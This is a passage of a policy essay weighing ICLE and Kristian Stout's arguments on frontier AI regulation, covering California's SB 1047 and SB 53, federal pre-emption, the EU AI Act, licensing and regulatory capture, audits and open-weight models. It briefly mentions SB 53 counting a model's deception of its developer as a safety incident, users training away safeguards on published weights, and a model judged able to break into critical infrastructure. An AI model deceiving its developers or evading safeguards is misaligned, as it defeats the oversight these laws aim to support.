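Supporters considered the requirements a modest burden. The committee called them "not onerous" and said they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. It quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that rules would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. Lawmaking is slow, new abilities are hard to predict, and models spread quickly. METR's later figures support the first point, since a bill can easily take seven months to pass. But the difficulty of prediction also weakens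 the case for early rules, because legislators had to guess which models would be dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than their use in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. His reasoning was close to the signatories' third objection and to Stout's preference for regulating uses. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

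### SB 53 and federal pre-emption

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out its terms. Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

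SB 53 addresses many of the objections in the 2024 letter. It has no $100 million test, compulsory audit, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a risky model. It is also more precise about deception than the 2023 federal order whose wording Stout criticized. A model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law is also weak, since the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all its duties.

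Four weeks after the signing, Stout, Fruits and Sperry told the White House that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety". They cited no study for this claim. Safety protocols and disclosures are SB 53's main tools. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their request for evidence before rules. ICLE quoted Stout as saying that precise rules should come only after agencies have gathered evidence from real-world use, but much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) value SB 53 because it produces such evidence. The free-market Reason Foundation makes a similar case in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, so Stout's general outlook doesn't require opposing the law. A month after the law took effect, Wiener himself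 thought it was too early to judge the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

The precedent Stout discusses most fully is closer to SB 53 than to having no special rules. In the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting most safety standards for passengers on private spacecraft until the industry had more experience. Stout and his co-authors credit this pause with helping the industry grow, but they also explain that the FAA still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected the general public, while operators had to disclose their vehicles' safety records. Unlike the passengers, victims of a cyberattack have not agreed to the risk. Congress has extended the pause several times, now to 2028, so a temporary bar on rules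 can last a long time.

An economic argument about "option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives, underlies the precedent. Suppose a safety rule would cost $40 million a year, there is an even chance that the danger is real, and waiting a year would settle the question. If a real danger would do $50 million of damage in that year, waiting is better because it saves $40 million at an expected cost of $25 million. If the damage would be $200 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to $100 million, and it is better to adopt the rule immediately. Stout, Fruits and Sperry cite a 1974 paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave option value as a reason to hold back the irreversible development of natural areas. Releasing an AI model can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A legislature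 can repeal a bad AI law, although firms may never recover what they lost under it.

Stout's case against state laws is stronger where it concerns geography. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork. Producers could raise separate herds for that market, but an AI developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, and the developer of a downloadable model can't control where people use it. Stout and his co-authors therefore want Congress to bar state rules on the design, development, training and validation of models, while leaving states their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. They base their proposal on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. If Congress used language as broad as that act's, SB 53 would probably be preempted.

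In 2025 the House backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Stout said would give lawmakers "breathing room" (International Center for Law & Economics, *House Reconciliation Bill's AI Provisions Prompt Debate Over Scope of State Preemption*). The Senate removed it on 1 July (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). A second attempt stalled that December. Reason (2025) cited Stout's arguments that month but judged that a separate bill would not get the 60 Senate votes it needed. New York, meanwhile, copied SB 53 (The New Republic, *Risk Assessment*).

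By June 2026 the debate had moved towards what a federal law should contain. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) describes a White House order on advanced AI, a bipartisan draft bill and a proposal from OpenAI that all appeared within about a week. National rules would not necessarily be light. A House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene after serious incidents involving some frontier systems, and it also uses a $100 million computing threshold.

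### The EU AI Act

The European Union already had a single law for its whole market, but Stout disliked it for its breadth. In 2023 ICLE complained that the draft AI Act could cover office software and spam filters, and that proposed amendments would stop even open-source sites such as GitHub from offering generative models. It also asked why police should not use facial recognition to find lost children or trafficking victims.

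The final Act, passed in 2024, met several of these complaints. It excludes simpler traditional software, and under certain conditions it lets police use live facial recognition to search for missing people and trafficking victims. A spam filter based on machine learning still counts as AI, but almost no duties apply to it because the Act's main obligations depend on the level of risk. Stout found the final text "less alarming" than the original proposal.

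His main remaining objection was to "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. Stout compared the definition to the Hand formula, since both involve the likelihood and severity of harm. But courts apply the formula to one defendant's conduct, while the Act presumes risk across a whole class of models.

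Stout's comparison between the Act's definition of systemic risk and the Hand formula is looser than he suggests, because the definition leaves out the cost of precautions. The Hand formula is used to decide whether someone should have taken a particular precaution, which requires knowing that cost. The Act's definition only identifies models that need closer attention, so a model can pose a systemic risk even if its developer has been perfectly careful.

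Scale also matters more under the Hand formula than Stout allows. Suppose each use of a model carries a one in 10 million chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 10 cents per use, too little to justify a 50-cent check each time. Over a billion uses, the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer would be negligent if it left out a one-time $20 million fix that removed the risk. The Act's test is cruder. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, however many people use the model. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception.

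The ban that ICLE feared in 2023 did not become law. Instead, the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and meet its copyright duties. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still meet the copyright duties.

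Some of the ambiguity Stout complained of remains. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and not for the general-purpose models inside them. Providers must therefore work out for themselves when a model's failure is serious enough to report.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers only on 2 August 2026. The separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start that day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

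## Whether licences, audits and limits on open models protect incumbents

Stout also asks who gains from regulating AI early. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. A month later, Stout and five colleagues replied in ICLE's filing to the NTIA that such an agency could shield OpenAI from new competitors, whether or not Altman wanted that.

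### Raising rivals' costs

The argument comes from the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman. In 1983 they described how a firm can gain market power by raising its rivals' costs more than its own. In 1987 they added that lobbying for regulation can have the same effect.

ICLE imagines a regulation that costs each company $1 million a year. That is 10 cents a user for a firm with 10 million users, and $10 a user for a firm with 100,000. If both charge $60 a year, the rule costs the small firm a sixth of its revenue and the large one less than 0.2%. The small firm may close or never start.

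A rule can also help the leading firm by raising prices. ICLE credits this point to Oliver Williamson, who wrote in 1968 about the Supreme Court case *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. A small coal company had alleged that large operators agreed with the miners' union to impose higher wages across the industry. Williamson showed that a dominant firm can profit from higher wages, even though it must pay them too, if they raise its smaller competitors' costs by more than its own, because those competitors' costs determine the market price.

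Suppose a rule adds $2 a unit to the small firms' costs and 50 cents to the leader's. If the price rises by $2, the leader earns an extra $1.50 on each unit. It will sell fewer units at the higher price, but if it used to earn $5 a unit and now earns $6.50, its total profit would fall only if it lost more than 23% of its sales.

The Supreme Court also held in *Pennington* that companies do not break antitrust law by lobbying for rules that harm competition. Competition authorities therefore can't punish a company for getting a licensing law passed, so legislators have to consider the law's effect on competition before they pass it. Tim Wu, who had advised President Biden on competition policy, shared this worry, and ICLE quotes his warning that licensing regimes are "the death of competition in most places they operate".

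The argument fails if the rule exempts small firms. If the leader pays 50 cents a unit and its rivals pay nothing, the rule doesn't push up the price, and the leader loses the 50 cents. Altman's proposal had such an exemption, since it covered only efforts above a certain level of capability, but ICLE did not discuss the exemption. An exemption doesn't help a start-up that wants to build a frontier model, because the start-up will cross the threshold just as it begins to threaten the leaders. But a company that is already spending $100 million on computing can pay $1 million for compliance. The greater risk to it is that an agency will refuse or delay its licence, particularly if it has no other product to sell while it waits.

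### Which companies backed frontier rules

Most of the leading companies opposed regulation once there was a specific text, which suggests that they did not expect to gain from it. In 2023, the year of Altman's testimony, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). OpenAI argued that foundation models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses.

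Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI bill, while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. Start-up founders and investors also opposed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill. After amendments it had asked for, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

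The pattern was similar for SB 53 in 2025. The California State Assembly listed Anthropic among the supporters, two industry groups as opponents, and three more as opposed unless the bill was amended. OpenAI also opposed it, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that surveys public statements. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google and Meta opposed New York's version, and Anthropic's policy lead criticized it. OpenAI also supported federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

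These positions count against the idea that frontier regulation benefits the leading companies, but they are consistent with Salop and Scheffman's theory. Both California bills put most of their costs on large developers, which could not have raised their prices to cover them. By ICLE's own reasoning, the bills were poorly suited to keeping out small competitors.

Anthropic's support is harder to interpret. It already published safety reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a competitor that published nothing. In a California State Senate press release, the office of SB 53's author said the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". A sceptic could call that raising rivals' costs. But without such a law, a careful company loses business to careless ones, and ending that disadvantage may be good for the public. Lobbying records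 can't settle which description is right, because that depends on whether the required tests and reports prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

By 2026 the leading companies were friendlier to national standards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Altman had called for a US-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported an American standards body. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord adds that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

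ICLE's argument applies better to this accord than to the California bills. The largest companies agreed to steps that some of them were already taking, so if Congress imposed the same steps on everyone, the extra cost would fall mainly on companies that had not signed. Critics who want stricter rules also object to industry influence. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticises most safety efforts as voluntary and led by industry, and objects that companies such as Scale AI helped set the testing standards of government institutes. The two criticisms are compatible, because a standard that is too weak to protect the public can still be expensive for a new company to meet.

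### Licences, explanations and audits

ICLE's other objections to licensing would hold even if the rule cost every firm the same. One is that licensing could delay fixes, because a developer that needs permission to release code may also need it to release a correction. If a flaw causes $1 million of damage a week and the agency takes eight weeks to approve the fix, the review costs the public $8 million. A licensing law could exempt urgent repairs, though someone would have to decide which changes qualified. ICLE also expects an agency to be too cautious, because it thinks officials tend to prefer blocking anything unpredictable.

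The second objection is that AI has too many uses for one agency to understand. Supporters of licensing had compared AI to railways and nuclear power, but ICLE thinks it is more like chemicals. One agency protects workers from dangerous substances, others deal with contaminated goods, and none licenses every use. Likewise, the medical device regulator should judge medical devices that contain AI. ICLE would accept licences in a few narrow areas, such as military weapons.

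Chemicals are a less helpful example than ICLE suggests. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical, and since 2016 the agency has had to assess the chemical's risks before production starts. The United States therefore combines a general check on new substances with separate rules for their uses. A licence for frontier models could work similarly. The licensing agency would test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which requires no knowledge of hospitals or transport.

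ICLE also urged the NTIA not to require that AI systems be "explainable". Even the developers of a large language model often can't say how it reached an answer, so a strict duty to explain could make the most advanced methods illegal. ICLE adds that many users are content with a system they don't understand if it is reliably accurate, and that a convincing but wrong explanation may give them false confidence. It suggests that regulators who want transparency ask about the development process, the inputs and the developer's general guidelines.

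This argument is persuasive about chatbots, but less so about decisions that affect a person's rights. American credit law has long required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, with no exception for lenders that use software. Stout wants existing law to govern AI, and this law already requires a kind of explanation.

ICLE's main objection to audits was their breadth. The NTIA had suggested that auditors might ask whether a developer had consulted the people its system affected, and whether using AI was a good idea at all. ICLE replied that nobody can consult everyone a general technology might affect, and that only a ban would satisfy such a test. It also cited the NTIA's own doubts that a narrow audit can create a false sense of safety, and that an auditor has to choose whose work to examine when one company trains a model, another supplies the data and a third sells the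 product.

The NTIA was not persuaded, and its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024, recommended that the government require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems, and keep registries of those systems, of audits and of harmful incidents. It also recommended guidance for auditors and standard disclosures, which it compared to nutrition labels. Its eight recommendations did not include a general licence for developers. The NTIA and ICLE therefore largely agreed on disclosure but disagreed sharply about compulsory audits. Better guidance may help auditors decide what to examine, but it won't make the audits cheap for small firms.

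American states have since moved towards disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts converge on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. ICLE suggested something similar in 2023, when it preferred transparency about how models are developed to explanations of their outputs. Disclosure costs companies less than an audit, but the public has to trust what they write. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that government bodies should check these claims, and that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models.

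### Voluntary standards and the federal AI institute

Stout distrusts some voluntary measures too. ICLE's *Kristian Stout on AI Regulatory Proposals* reproduces his remarks to the conservative news site Townhall about an institute that began as a standards body and could become "a de-facto regulatory authority". His description fits the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST. He expected market pressure, government contracts and deferential judges to turn the institute's guidelines into requirements. He also feared that developers would all train on government-endorsed datasets, making their models too alike.

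The process he describes is real. An industry commentator told CPO Magazine that NIST's voluntary security frameworks "gain teeth" once buyers, auditors, insurers and regulators expect companies to follow them. Stout doesn't always object to such arrangements. His 2021 plan for online platforms would have shielded a company that followed certified practices from most lawsuits.

The institute did not become the powerful regulator he feared. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept its voluntary testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Six months later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader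 and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

Stout's worry about informal pressure now applies more to the White House. In July 2026 the administration was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it would cover or whether it was truly voluntary. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy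 favours incumbents because large companies can ask officials what they expect, while newcomers have no published text to consult.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, would rely instead on private standards written through processes open to many groups. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is out of reach. It would answer Stout's objection to government endorsement, but not the AI Now Institute's concern about industry influence.

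### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. In his March 2024 filing, Stout asked the government to stay neutral between open and closed development. Outsiders can inspect an open model and adapt it cheaply, while the owner of a closed one can impose a security standard quickly and offer a simpler product. He draws a comparison with Linux, an open-source operating system that is popular with programmers but rare on home computers. Companies also mix the two approaches, as Anthropic did when it asked the public to help write principles for a model it kept closed. Stout concludes that a regulator can't know in advance which approach is better.

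Neutrality is sensible as competition policy but harder to apply to safety, because an open developer may be unable to meet a duty that sounds neutral. ICLE gave an example in its September 2024 comments. NIST's draft guidance advised developers to protect their weights from theft and limit access to them. That makes no sense for a project that exists to give its weights away. ICLE warned that such advice would push the field towards closed models and concentrate power in a few large companies.

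Stout's attack on the term "dual-use foundation model" is less careful. President Biden's 2023 order applied it to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, health or safety. Stout objects that almost any tool is dual-use, including encryption, and asks how a developer in a garage could commit to open source if the order covered TensorFlow and PyTorch. Those are programming libraries, not trained models, and few developers working alone train a model of that size. He is right that "dual use" means little by itself, but the order's definition added limits of size and ability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

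In July 2024 the NTIA proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what already exists. Under this test, the risk from open models must be greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies, and from models already released. The NTIA advised the government to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them. ICLE endorsed the test as second best to a rule based on observed harm.

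Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with ordinary tools, 5% with a closed model and 6% with a new open one. Publishing the new model's weights adds one percentage point of risk. If an older open model already gives the attacker a 5.8% chance, the new release adds only 0.2 points. Counting only the added risk is fairer than attributing the whole 6% to the new model, but it can make each release in a series look harmless. Ten successive releases that each add 0.2 points would together raise the attacker's chance of success by two points.

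The main argument for restricting some models is that publication is permanent. Once a company has published the weights, it can no longer ban an abusive user or fix a flaw for everyone, and users can cheaply train away the safeguards. ICLE thinks open-source communities often regulate themselves, and cites the Hugging Face page for GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive web forum. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, did block downloads, but only after people had taken copies.

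A rule based on observed harm can't deal with this problem, because copies of the model will have spread widely by the time anyone observes the harm. ICLE's second choice, a rule based on marginal risk, is better here than its first, because a regulator can estimate marginal risk before release by testing what a model adds to the tools people already have.

ICLE warned in 2024, however, that if the United States broadly restricted open models, developers around the world might turn to models from other countries, including countries that lack basic American legal norms. Americans could still download foreign models, but American companies that sell closed models would face less competition at home, which is the result Stout fears. A ban would also hurt an incumbent, though, because Meta has released open-weight models.

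The danger is already real in cybersecurity, where AI models have found and exploited software flaws that nobody knew about, as Ziosi notes. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and warned within a week that it could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic could limit access to Mythos because it had kept the weights. After such a warning, defenders need to repair their systems before someone publishes an equally capable model.

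An open model with Mythos's abilities would not automatically meet the NTIA's conditions. Publishing its weights would add a great deal of risk if no other publicly available model could do what Mythos did, but little if attackers could already get the same help from a closed model or another open one.

A ban on future releases also couldn't remove models that people had already downloaded. Defenders, too, can use capable models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. For ordinary hacking, delaying a release to give defenders time to do this looks more useful than permanently limiting publication.

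The balance is different for a model that would help someone make a biological weapon. One success could kill many people, and there is no equivalent of a software update to protect them. Stout accepts controls on that kind of help. If tests showed that a model added substantially to what existing tools offer, a rule against publishing its weights would fit his exception and would not affect most open models.
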